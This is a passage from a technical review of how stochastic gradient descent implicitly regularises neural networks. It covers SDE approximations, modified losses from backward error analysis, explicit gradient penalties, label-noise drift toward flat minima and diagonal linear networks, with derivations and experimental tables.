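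The SDE supports the linear scaling rule. The batch size b enters the equation only through ηΣ, which is proportional to η/b, so the equation doesn't change if η grows in proportion to b. Malladi and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and colleagues with seeing that the SDE is the right basis for comparing batch sizes. Looking at a single step seems to give a different rule, because the variance of its noise is proportional to η²/b, and keeping this constant requires η to grow only as √b. Hoffer and colleagues recommended a square-root rule for this kind of reason.

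The two rules differ because a larger batch means fewer steps per epoch. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps with b = 256 and η = 0.1. With b = 1,024, the same number of epochs takes 250 steps. Under the linear rule, η becomes 0.4, so the training time η × steps is 100 in both cases. The accumulated noise, which is proportional to steps × η²/b, is also the same. Under the square-root rule, η becomes 0.2, the training time halves, and the accumulated noise falls to a quarter.

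This derivation assumes that the SDE describes SGD well at both settings, but the rule can hold even when it doesn't, so a successful test of the rule is weak evidence for the SDE. Suppose the gradient of every example is constant, so that the loss has no curvature. One step at rate 4η on a batch of 4b examples then moves the parameters exactly as far as four steps at rate η, one on each quarter of that batch. The linear rule is therefore exact for any learning rate and any noise, including noise that is far from Gaussian. Li, Malladi and Arora give a similar example, in which the rule works at every rate and batch size although SGD never comes close to its SDE.

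Curvature limits how many small steps one large step can replace. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ and no noise, four steps at rate η multiply the error by (1 − ηλ)⁴, and one step at rate 4η multiplies it by 1 − 4ηλ. For ηλ = 0.01 the factors are 0.961 and 0.960. For ηλ = 0.3 they are 0.24 and −0.2. For ηλ = 0.6 they are 0.03 and −1.4, so the small steps converge quickly but repeated large steps diverge.

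## Finite steps as a change to the loss (2020–2021)

The SDE approximation keeps the noise of SGD but leaves out the length of its steps. From 2020, another group of researchers studied the step length instead. They looked for a smooth path that gradient descent follows more closely than it follows gradient flow. To a first approximation, this path is also a gradient flow, but on a loss with an extra term. This term acts like a regulariser with strength proportional to the learning rate, so it might explain why larger rates lead to different solutions.

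### A differential equation that fits the steps

Numerical analysts usually judge a method by how far its output lies from the exact solution of the original equation. Backward error analysis instead finds a different equation, called the modified equation, that the output solves more accurately. Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation in steps, applied to gradient flow. Backward error analysis therefore applies to it directly, as Barrett and Dherin (2020) showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*.

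Gradient flow obeys dw/dt = −∇L. Differentiating again gives its acceleration:

d²w/dt² = −H dw/dt = H∇L

Over a time η, gradient flow therefore moves from w to

w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³

Gradient descent moves to w − η∇L, without the third term. Now add an unknown correction f to the flow, so that dw/dt = −∇L + ηf. Over a time η the corrected flow moves to

w − η∇L + η²f + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³

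This agrees with gradient descent up to order η² if f = −½H∇L. By the chain rule, the gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, so f = −¼∇|∇L|². The corrected flow is then gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

One step of gradient descent differs from this flow by an amount of order η³, compared with η² for ordinary gradient flow. Li, Tai and E had already included the same term in the drift of their second-order SDE. Barrett and Dherin interpreted the term as a regulariser that favours paths where the loss is less steep. *Learning the identity* (2026) uses the same calculation as one step in deriving its own modified loss.

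### How a penalty that vanishes at the minimum can matter

The penalty is zero at every local minimum of L because the gradient is zero there. Every local minimum of L is therefore also a local minimum of the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin stress that the penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape from a local minimum, so it can only change which one gradient descent reaches.

They illustrate this with a model that has two parameters, a and b, and predicts abx from x. For one data point the loss is L = ½r², where r = y − abx is the error, and every point on the curve ab = y/x fits perfectly. The squared gradient is 2x²(a² + b²)L, so the modified loss is

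L × (1 + (η/2)x²(a² + b²))

Both losses are zero on the same curve. Gradient flow on L keeps a² − b² constant, so the starting point determines where on the curve it ends. A step of gradient descent instead multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²x²r². If ηx|r| is below 1, each step brings a and b closer to equal size. This moves the endpoint towards the solutions nearest the origin, which also have the lowest sharpness, x²(a² + b²). Gradient flow on the modified loss shrinks a² − b² by the same amount per step, up to higher-order terms. In Barrett and Dherin's simulations, larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller norm.

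Their evidence from neural networks is less direct. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training set, those trained at higher rates tended to have smaller average squared gradients and higher test accuracy, both measured when test accuracy peaked. Changing the learning rate has other effects, so Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly. This raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, by more than 12% on CIFAR-10. Since they could choose the coefficient freely, the result shows that penalising gradients can help, but not that the implicit penalty is strong enough to have this effect.

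Barrett and Dherin also concluded that larger networks are regularised more strongly, because they write the penalty's coefficient as ηp/4, where p is the number of parameters. But the penalty is an average over the p parameters, so p cancels out of the modified loss. Their conclusion therefore depends on the experiments, not the derivation.

One can also try to measure the coefficient. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) calibrates a general estimator against the known value from Barrett and Dherin. The estimator compares gradient descent with gradient flow, so it needs an accurate solution of the flow. Euler's method with smaller steps would put part of the penalty into this reference solution. If each step were divided into ten sub-steps, the reference would have its own penalty, a tenth as strong.

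### SGD that visits each example once per epoch

In 2021, Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the calculation to SGD that shuffles the data and uses each minibatch once per epoch. Let there be m = n/b minibatches with losses L₁, …, L_m, gradients ∇Lⱼ and Hessians Hⱼ. Expanding one epoch around its starting point gives a total movement of

−mη∇L + η² Σ Hⱼ∇Lᵢ + terms of order (mη)³

where the sum runs over all pairs in which minibatch i comes before minibatch j. It arises because each step changes the gradients that later steps use.

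The first term doesn't depend on the order of the minibatches. In the second, each pair appears in either order with equal probability, so its average over all orders is

½η² (m²H∇L − Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Lⱼ)

The subtracted sum is there because a minibatch never comes before itself. Gradient flow over the same time, mη, also contains the term ½m²η²H∇L. The only difference left is −½η² Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Lⱼ, which equals −¼η² times the gradient of Σⱼ |∇Lⱼ|². Spread over a time mη, this corresponds to the modified loss

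L + (η/4) × (1/m) Σⱼ |∇Lⱼ|²

The penalty now applies to the average squared minibatch gradient. As with any average of squares, it splits into the square of the mean and the spread around the mean. Write Γ for the average of |∇ℓᵢ − ∇L|² over the training examples. Averaging over random divisions of the data into minibatches turns the modified loss into

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4b) × ((n − b)/(n − 1)) × Γ

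The first penalty is Barrett and Dherin's. The second penalises differences between the gradients of individual examples, and it disappears for full-batch training, where b = n. When the batch is much smaller than the dataset, (n − b)/(n − 1) is close to 1 and the strength of the second penalty is proportional to η/b. The linear scaling rule keeps this ratio constant, so the second penalty gives a reason for the rule without using an SDE. The strength of the first penalty depends only on η, so it grows when the rule increases η and b together.

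A case with one parameter and two minibatches shows where the second penalty comes from. The minibatch losses are ½w² and (3/2)(w − 1)². Their average is smallest at w = 0.75, where the two gradients are 0.75 and −0.75, so they cancel and gradient descent doesn't move. The table shows where two steps of SGD from this point lead with η = 0.01.

| Minibatches used, in order | w after two steps |
|---|---|
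| First, second | 0.750225 |
| Second, first | 0.749925 |
| First, first | 0.735075 |
| Second, second | 0.764775 |

If SGD draws minibatches independently, all four rows are equally likely and the average is exactly 0.75, the same as for gradient descent. With shuffling, only the first two rows can occur, and their average is 0.750075. This shift matches the formula and is towards w = 0.9, where the average squared minibatch gradient is smallest.

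Over many epochs the shifts add up until the pull of the loss balances them. The average position at the end of an epoch settles at 0.75189, close to the modified loss's minimum at 0.75185. At η = 0.5, where η times the curvature of the second minibatch is 1.5, the average settles at 0.90, but the modified loss has its minimum at 0.81. At this moderate rate the theory predicts the right direction but less than half of the actual shift.

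The result of Smith, Dherin and colleagues is about the mean over all shuffles, not a single run. But shuffling makes single runs much less noisy at the end of an epoch, because the terms of order η add up to the same total in any order. Beneventano points out in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) that the remaining noise comes only from terms of order η² and above. In the example, the standard deviation after two steps is about 0.00015 with shuffling and 0.0105 with independent draws. Consistent with this, *Stochastic Learning under Random Reshuffling with Constant Step-sizes* (2018) found that the mean squared distance from the optimum settles at order η² with shuffling and order η with independent draws.

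### The rate has to be small over a whole epoch

The expansion treats an epoch as one short movement, so it is accurate only if mηλ is small, where m is the number of steps in an epoch and λ is the sharpness. This is a much stricter condition than a small ηλ. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and batches of 64, an epoch has 781 steps. If η = 0.001 and the sharpness is 100, ηλ is only 0.1, but mηλ is about 78.

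Beneventano collected typical settings for image classifiers and found that mη ranged from 0.004, for CIFAR-100 with batches of 4,096, to 470, for ImageNet with batches of 256. Most of these runs used momentum, which he estimates makes the effective values ten times larger. The theorem of Smith, Dherin and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to most ordinary training, even at learning rates usually considered small.

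Its prediction may still hold in part. Beneventano dropped the condition on curvature and required only that mη times the gradient be small, which is more realistic late in training. The mean path still differs from gradient descent by a step on a regulariser, but the regulariser's weight now depends on the direction. In directions with little curvature, the weight is mη/4, as in the small-rate theory. Where mηλ is large, the weight on the gradient spread is much smaller, roughly 1/(2λ). For example, if mη = 78 and λ = 1, the weight falls from 19.5 to 0.5.

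According to Beneventano, SGD with shuffling therefore behaves like SGD with independent draws along steep directions and reduces the gradient spread along flat ones. This more general analysis reaches a weaker conclusion. Because the regulariser depends on the path, he could not in general describe SGD as descending a single modified loss, and he could not say which minima it converges to.

### Adding the penalty to the loss

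If larger learning rates generalise better because of the implicit penalty, adding that penalty explicitly should reproduce the benefit at a small rate, where the implicit version is negligible. Smith, Dherin and colleagues tested this and found that the explicit penalty did improve test accuracy at small rates. It could also give moderately larger batches some of the advantage of small ones, but the researchers expected this to fail for very large batches. On their account, the average effect of random minibatches on the parameters is deterministic, so a deterministic algorithm could in principle reproduce it.

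*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* took this further by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full batches. The team started from a well-tuned SGD baseline and changed the full-batch method in stages. In the main experiments, every run used random flips and crops of the images. The penalty had the coefficient η/4 from the theory, and the team computed it on blocks of examples that stayed fixed during training.

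| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, baseline settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same with the penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70 |
| The same with the learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54 |
| The same with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

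Longer training and clipping, which caps the length of each step, closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points of the accuracy gap between the full-batch method and SGD. The penalty accounts for most of the rest. Without the penalty, doubling the learning rate slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%, so the gain from the higher rate depended on the penalty. Adding the penalty to SGD made little difference (95.81%), which is consistent with SGD already having a similar bias.

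The team also removed the randomness of the flips and crops by fixing ten altered copies of every image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. This run involved no random sampling, but its penalty used the gradients of separate blocks, which contain information about how gradients differ between examples that a single full gradient lacks.

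This doesn't show that the small-rate formula explains how SGD works. The team notes that the theory doesn't guarantee any benefit at the step sizes they used. Leaving momentum aside, the coefficient at the doubled rate was up to eight times what the formula gives for the SGD baseline, because the learning rate peaked at 0.8 rather than the baseline's 0.1. SGD with independent draws reached the same 95.70% as SGD with shuffling, although independent draws don't produce the second penalty in the mean path. Either that penalty matters little in this setting or independent draws have a similar effect in another way.

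Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tested the penalty on four image datasets in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. They compared SGD using batches of 128 examples with SGD using batches of 5,120, then added a penalty on the gradients of groups of 128 examples within the large batches. They tuned the learning rate and the penalty's coefficient separately for each method.

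| Test accuracy of a ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Batches of 5,120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Batches of 5,120 with the penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |

The penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy on all four datasets. A variant that draws labels from the model's own predictions did better on three of them, matching or exceeding the accuracy of small-batch training. Penalising the network's sensitivity to its parameters without using the loss did not recover small-batch accuracy.

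Using groups of 2,560 examples instead of 128 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 64.23%, below that of large batches with no penalty, and on Tiny-ImageNet to 31.96%. The split into two penalties suggests that this happened because larger groups have gradients closer to the full gradient, so the spread makes up a much smaller share of the penalty. Raising the coefficient penalises the spread more, but it also penalises the full gradient more. The benefit therefore seems to come from penalising the spread between small groups of examples, at least in these experiments.

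Training with such penalties requires the gradient of the squared gradient norm, which involves the Hessian H. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes two standard methods, differentiating twice and finite differences. The full-batch experiments used finite differences, which approximate H∇L with one extra gradient computation, taken after a tiny step ε∇L, and divide the change in the gradient by ε.

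### The correction series ends at ηλ = 1

A quadratic shows how far the modified loss can be trusted, because the exact answer is available. For L = ½λw², gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. A flow that decays at rate r multiplies it by e^(−rη) in the same time. The two agree if

r = −ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ(1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ)²/3 + …)

Gradient flow keeps only the first term, λ. Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, ½λ(1 + ηλ/2)w², gives the first two. At ηλ = 0.5, the exact rate is 1.386λ and the modified loss gives 1.25λ. The next table compares the resulting factors by which w changes in one step.

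| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | First correction | First two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.407 | 0.271 | 0.213 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.024 |

At ηλ = 0.5, the first correction removes about two thirds of the error of gradient flow. At 0.9 it removes less than half, and adding further corrections reduces the error slowly. At ηλ = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step, which a continuous flow could match only with an infinite decay rate, and the series diverges. Above 1, extra terms push the predicted factor towards zero, but the true factor is negative.

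No other choice of corrections can solve this problem. At ηλ = 1.5, gradient descent goes from 1 to −0.5 and then to 0.25. A continuous path through these points crosses zero moving down and later crosses it moving up. But in a real flow dw/dt = f(w) with one parameter, the velocity depends only on w, so every crossing of zero must go in the same direction. No such flow can follow gradient descent here, even though gradient descent converges. The method therefore fails at half the stability threshold. The modified loss also still predicts convergence when ηλ exceeds 2, where gradient descent diverges.

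Barrett and Dherin find that the approximation is good for learning rates below CR/M, where M bounds the gradient within a distance R of the starting point and C is a constant that depends on the numerical method. They call this the "moderate learning rate regime" and say their experiments strongly suggest that it overlaps substantially with the rates used in practice, but they don't calculate the bound for a network. On a quadratic, R/M is always below 1/λ, so their condition also limits ηλ, and their moderate regime is not the one needed to study ηλ of order 1 or more.

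### Attempts at repair

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, avoid the obstacle by letting the parameters take complex values. They worked out the whole series of corrections, apart from terms with third or higher derivatives of the loss. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with curvature λ, the series adds up to the gradient times

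ln(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ)

They use this formula to define the principal flow. When ηλ is below 1, the coefficient is real and negative, and the flow descends. When ηλ exceeds 1, the logarithm equals ln(ηλ − 1) + iπ. On the quadratic, the size of w then changes by a factor of ηλ − 1 per step while w rotates half a turn around zero in the complex plane. Each step therefore ends with w real again and its sign reversed, without w having passed through zero. The real part of the coefficient is positive when ηλ exceeds 2, so the principal flow also diverges where gradient descent does.

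The principal flow matches gradient descent exactly on quadratic losses. On a small network, where Rosca and colleagues could compute the flow directly, it followed gradient descent better than the earlier flows over a few steps. Over longer runs with sharpness above 2/η, its error grew, probably because nothing forces the parameters back to real values after each step when the loss isn't quadratic. Simulating the flow for a large network takes too much computation, because it requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each step. For large networks, Rosca and colleagues therefore predicted only the gradient along the sharpest direction, and the principal flow again gave the best predictions.

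The principal flow also loses much of what made the modified loss attractive. In general it isn't the gradient flow of any real loss, so it no longer identifies a quantity that gradient descent penalises. And it omits the terms with third derivatives, which can matter most where training is unstable. On a curved two-parameter test function, Rosca and colleagues found that one such term could restabilise a path that the principal flow alone made unstable. (Later work gives up following each step and instead describes a time-averaged path, which can stay smooth while the parameters oscillate.)

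Other repairs concern shuffling. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, avoid the average over shuffles by letting the modified loss depend on the starting point w₀ and on the actual minibatches. For two steps, on minibatches with losses L₁ and L₂ and average loss L, it is

L + (η/2)|∇L|² − (η/2) ∇L₂(w)·∇L₁(w₀)

The last term rewards agreement between the second minibatch's gradient and the gradient used in the first step. It can also reward larger gradients, which works against the penalty before it. The formula applies to short stretches of training as well as whole epochs, but the learning rate times the number of steps must still be small. Because the loss changes with every new starting point, the formula doesn't directly predict where a long run will end.

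Perko (2025), in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement*, returns to the model of reordered noise from the previous section. The noise in this model adds up to the same total in every epoch, whereas an ordinary SDE keeps adding new randomness. Perko proves that the process converges to a random point if the learning rate decays suitably and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature has a positive lower bound everywhere.

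In linear regression, that point has the same mean and covariance as the ordinary least-squares estimate from a finite sample, which is where SGD on a fixed dataset should end up. The model therefore describes SGD on shuffled data over many epochs more accurately. But its noise has constant covariance, so no region has a smaller gradient spread than any other, and the model omits the penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived. The model is also continuous in time, so it doesn't reproduce the sign changes that gradient descent makes when ηλ is above 1.

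## Slow movement among solutions that fit the data (2020–2022)

The modified losses in the previous section describe how training approaches a solution. But a large network has many adjacent solutions, so the parameters can keep moving after the loss has stopped falling. Theorists have shown that noise can then push SGD along the set of solutions, slowly but in a consistent direction. The movement becomes visible only in runs much longer than the SDE theorems cover.

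### Two stages of training

Let the model's prediction on example i be fᵢ(w), and let the loss be ℓᵢ = ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)². A perfect fit satisfies n equations, one per example. If the model has p parameters and the gradients ∇fᵢ are linearly independent, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. The loss is constant along this surface and rises in the other n directions.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, distinguish two stages of SGD at a small learning rate η. In the first, SGD follows gradient flow to the surface of solutions that fit the data, which takes about 1/η steps. In the second, it moves along that surface over about 1/η² steps. For η = 0.001, the stages take roughly a thousand and a million steps. Crossing a barrier into a separate valley would take far longer. The work was partly motivated by experiments in which networks trained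 at small rates generalised as well as those trained at larger rates when training ran for longer.

The fixed-time theorem for the SDE does not cover the second stage. It applies to T/η steps and allows an error of order η. The slow movement has a speed of order η² per step, so over T/η steps it adds up to a distance of order η, no larger than the allowed error. To reach 1/η² steps, T would have to grow as 1/η, and the constant in the error bound depends on T. The SDE may still describe the second stage correctly, and Li, Wang and Arora start from it in their informal derivation, but a proof for that stage requires a different argument.

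### A model with two parameters

The slow movement can be calculated almost exactly in a small model with prediction uv, target 1 and loss ½(uv − 1)². Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits perfectly. Now use label noise, which means adding fresh random noise ξ to the target at every step, with mean zero and variance σ². If r = uv − 1 − ξ is the noisy residual, one step of SGD replaces u by u − ηrv and v by v − ηru. The terms with a single factor of η cancel in the difference of squares:

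(u − ηrv)² − (v − ηru)² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Barrett and Dherin's example in the previous section follows the same rule. There, r tends to zero as training converges, so the imbalance u² − v² soon stops changing. With label noise, r² stays near σ² for as long as training continues, so the imbalance keeps changing. Each change depends on r only through r², so positive and negative noise can't cancel.

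The point (4, 1/4) fits perfectly and has an imbalance of 15.94. If SGD starts there with η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, and r² averages 1, each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.9999, so halving it takes ln 2/0.0001 ≈ 6,930 steps.

A slightly better estimate includes the fluctuations of uv around 1. The curvature across the curve is λ = u² + v², which is 16.06 at the start, and the noise gives uv a variance of about ηλσ²/(2 − ηλ). Adding this to σ² gives r² an average of

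2σ²/(2 − ηλ)

This is 1.09 at the start and 1.04 when the imbalance has halved, which lowers the estimate to about 6,500 steps. The parameters are then near (2.84, 0.35) and the curvature is 8.2. They eventually approach (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, the lowest on the curve. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, gives the rate near that balanced point as η²σ²/(1 − η) per step, which agrees with the formula above for λ = 2.

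The next table shows how the two time scales separate as η falls. The first count is for a small error in uv near the starting point, without noise.

| η | Steps to halve the error in uv | Steps to halve the imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 6,500 |
| 0.001 | 43 | 689,000 |
| 0.0001 | 431 | 69 million |

### Why label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian

In the example, label noise moves the parameters to the solution with the lowest curvature. The same happens in larger models, and a valley of varying width shows why. Let the loss be ½h(y)x², where h is positive. The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, and h(y) is the curvature across it. The slope along the valley is ½h′(y)x², which is zero on the floor. Anywhere else, gradient descent moves y towards the wider part of the valley, where h is lower.

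Noise keeps x away from zero, so this pull never quite stops. Suppose the noise in x has variance σ²h(y). By the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck formula from the section on SDEs, x² then averages ησ²h/(2h) = ησ²/2. One step changes y on average by

−η × ½h′(y) × ησ²/2 = −¼η²σ²h′(y)

One factor of η comes from the step and the other from the size of the fluctuations.

Label noise has exactly the variance assumed here. At a perfect fit, the gradient for example i with noisy label yᵢ + ξ is −ξ∇fᵢ. With one example per step, its covariance is

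Σ = σ² × (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

The Hessian H of the loss is the same average plus a term containing the residuals fᵢ − yᵢ, which are zero at a perfect fit, so Σ = σ²H. H is zero along the surface of solutions, so label noise doesn't push the parameters along the surface directly. Fluctuations across the surface have the same variance, ησ²/2, in every direction, so the pulls from these directions add up with equal weights. The average movement per step is therefore −¼η²σ² times the gradient of the trace of H along the surface. For batches of b examples, σ²/b replaces σ².

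The drift depends on the noise. If the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere in the valley, x² averages ησ²/(2h), and y moves down the slope of ln h instead of h. Noise of this kind also acts along the valley, and over 1/η² steps it adds a random walk whose spread doesn't shrink with η. In general, there may be no fixed quantity that the drift reduces. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) constructs an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

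### Katzenberger's theorem

The valley calculation assumes that the average of x² settles while y is fixed. A proof for long runs has to separate the fast movement in x from the slow movement in y, even though both happen at once. Expanding the loss around a single point on the surface doesn't work, because SGD travels too far from that point over 1/η² steps.

Li, Wang and Arora adapt a limit theorem that Katzenberger published in 1991. Instead of the parameters w, they follow Φ(w), the point at which gradient flow from w would land on the surface. If time is counted in units of 1/η² steps, the SDE becomes

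dX = −(1/η)∇L(X) dt + Σ(X)^(1/2) dW

The first term grows without limit as η tends to zero, but it drops out of the equation for Φ(X) because moving along gradient flow doesn't change the landing point. The remaining contributions are the part of the noise that acts along the surface and a term from the curvature of Φ. When w fluctuates, this curvature makes the average of Φ(w) differ from Φ at the average w by half the second derivatives of Φ times Σ.

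In the two-parameter model, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so this imbalance identifies the landing point. The exact rule for the imbalance is therefore also an equation for Φ.

Katzenberger proved that processes of this type converge to a random process that stays on the surface, but he left the derivatives of Φ in general form. Li, Wang and Arora express them through the second and third derivatives of the loss. They also replace one of his conditions, which is hard to check for SGD, with a condition on the limiting process alone. For label noise, the limit is deterministic, and the parameters follow gradient flow on (σ²/4) tr(H) along the surface.

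### Three theorems and what they assume

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved the first of these results in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. Their regulariser is the average of |∇fᵢ|² over the training examples, which equals the trace of H at a perfect fit. They showed that SGD with label noise leaves the neighbourhood of a solution if it can lower this average without worsening the fit, and otherwise stays close for at least η^(−1.6) steps. In that time it moves a distance of order η^0.4, which tends to zero with η. The two 2021 papers extend the analysis to long distances in different ways.

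| | Blanc and colleagues | Damian and colleagues | Li, Wang and Arora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Small enough for the curvatures at the solution | Below 2/ℓ by a fixed margin, with ησ²/b small | Tends to zero |
| Noise | Independent, bounded label noise | Label noise, with extensions to momentum and classification | Any covariance that depends on the parameters |
| Model and solutions | Model has bounded derivatives up to the third; training starts near a perfect fit | Model and its first two derivatives are Lipschitz; the loss isn't too flat near its minimum; training starts near a perfect fit | Solutions form a smooth surface on which H has constant rank; gradient flow from nearby ends on it |
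| Length of run | η^(−1.6) steps | Polynomial in 1/η and the required accuracy | T/η² steps for a fixed T |
| Conclusion | SGD leaves points where the regulariser can fall | SGD comes close to an approximate stationary point of a regularised loss | The distribution of the parameters converges to that of a process on the surface |

Li, Wang and Arora also require the limiting process to stay in the region where gradient flow leads to the surface. Their theorem describes the path in the most detail, but it holds only in the limit and does not estimate the error at a given η.

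The result of Damian and colleagues is the exception to the rule that these proofs need a small learning rate. The product ησ²/b has to be small, but weak noise or large batches can achieve that at a moderate η. Their regulariser is a sum over the eigenvalues λᵢ of H:

R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2) = Σᵢ (λᵢ/4 + ηλᵢ²/16 + …)

For small η, R is a quarter of the trace. At larger η it penalises high curvatures more heavily. Its slope with respect to λᵢ is ¼ × 2/(2 − ηλᵢ), and the factor 2/(2 − ηλᵢ) also appears in the average of r² in the two-parameter model. It equals 2 at ηλᵢ = 1 and 4 at ηλᵢ = 1.5. As ηλ approaches 2 for the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue's term dominates R, which then penalises the sharpness instead of the trace.

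The learning rates this theorem allows still do not reach the stability threshold. Its constant ℓ is larger than the sharpness of the training loss may suggest, because it bounds |∇fᵢ|² for every example at every w. At a perfect fit, |∇fᵢ|² is the curvature of the loss on example i alone. The theorem therefore allows rates that are moderate in both senses, but not rates at which even one example's loss is unstable.

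### Experiments, and SGD without label noise

Experiments show the two stages. Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error soon fell close to zero both with and without label noise. The test error then levelled off at a high value without noise, but with noise it kept falling to zero over a time proportional to 1/η². They also fitted 12 points on a plane with small two-layer networks. Without label noise, each initialisation led to a different wiggly curve, but with it all ten runs ended with simple curves made of nearly straight pieces.

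Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2. They started from two solutions that already classified every training image correctly. One came from full-batch training and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from a network that had first memorised random labels and had 48%. Training with label noise raised the first solution's test accuracy to that of ordinary SGD and the second's to within one percentage point of it. The trace of the Hessian fell at the same time and was strongly correlated with test accuracy.

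Ordinary SGD would have stayed at a perfect fit because every minibatch gradient is zero there. The theorem of Li, Wang and Arora covers any noise covariance, but it therefore predicts no second stage for a model that fits every example under squared loss, unless someone adds noise. Blanc and colleagues suggest that the theory might still be relevant to ordinary SGD when the data is hard to fit. SGD with label noise of ±δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, with labels yᵢ + δ and yᵢ − δ, and no model can fit both copies. SGD on other data that is hard to fit may behave similarly while the gradients stay large, but they didn't prove this.

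Later work extends the analysis to other algorithms and models. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) derives the slow drift for Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, and finds that under label noise Adam reduces a different measure of curvature from the trace. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) attributes the effect in two-layer linear networks to oscillations of the second layer, which gradually shrink the weights.

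### Diagonal linear networks

SGD without label noise can still influence the solution before it reaches a perfect fit. A 2022 presentation by Li, Wang and Arora names only one type of network for which anyone had worked this out, the diagonal linear network. It is a linear model with predictions xᵀβ, but training acts on two parameters for each coefficient:

βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, or equivalently βⱼ = aⱼ² − cⱼ²

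Setting u = a + c and v = a − c in the first form gives the second, apart from variable names. The model can represent the same functions as linear regression, but its loss is not quadratic in the parameters, and the training path affects which solution it reaches.

Suppose training starts with every aⱼ and cⱼ equal to α, so that β = 0. Gradient flow then ends at the perfect fit that minimises a function φ_α(β). In the kernel or lazy regime, where α is large, φ_α behaves like the sum of the squared coefficients, and the result resembles the minimum-norm solution of linear regression. In the rich regime, where α is small, φ_α behaves like the sum of the absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm), which favours sparse solutions, with most coefficients at zero. A small α therefore helps when the true coefficients are sparse, but it slows training because the gradient vanishes where all parameters are zero.

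Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study an SDE for this model whose noise shrinks with the loss, as minibatch noise does. They prove that, with high probability, the process converges to a perfect fit that minimises the same function φ, but with a smaller starting scale:

α∞ = α exp(−2ηsⱼ ∫ L dt)

Here sⱼ is the mean square of feature j, and the integral of the training loss is taken over all of training. SGD therefore reaches the solution that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller initialisation, which is sparser. The effect is stronger when the loss falls more slowly.

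The two-parameter model explains the formula. A step of SGD on one example multiplies aⱼcⱼ by exactly 1 − η²r²xⱼ², where r is the residual and xⱼ is the example's feature j. Gradient flow keeps this product constant at α², but SGD shrinks it until the residuals reach zero. Adding up the reductions over all steps gives the integral of the loss.

Pesme and colleagues checked this with 40 examples, 100 features and five nonzero coefficients. Over a range of starting scales, SGD had a lower test loss than gradient descent, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. When they calculated α∞ from an SGD run and started gradient descent there, it reached nearly the same solution as SGD. Simulations of the SDE also gave training and test losses close to those of SGD.

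These runs used the largest learning rate at which training converged, and the theorem doesn't cover such rates. If the five coefficients have size 1 and α = 0.1, its explicit condition allows η up to about 0.000005, even for a guaranteed success probability of only one half. At that rate, α∞ would be less than 0.01% below α. The useful effect in the experiments therefore comes from rates far above the proven range. Pesme and colleagues consider part of their condition an artefact of the proof and suggest a limit closer to 1/(λ_max‖β‖₁), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance and ‖β‖₁ the ℓ₁ norm. In this example that is about 0.03. (Later papers analyse the discrete algorithm with large steps directly.)

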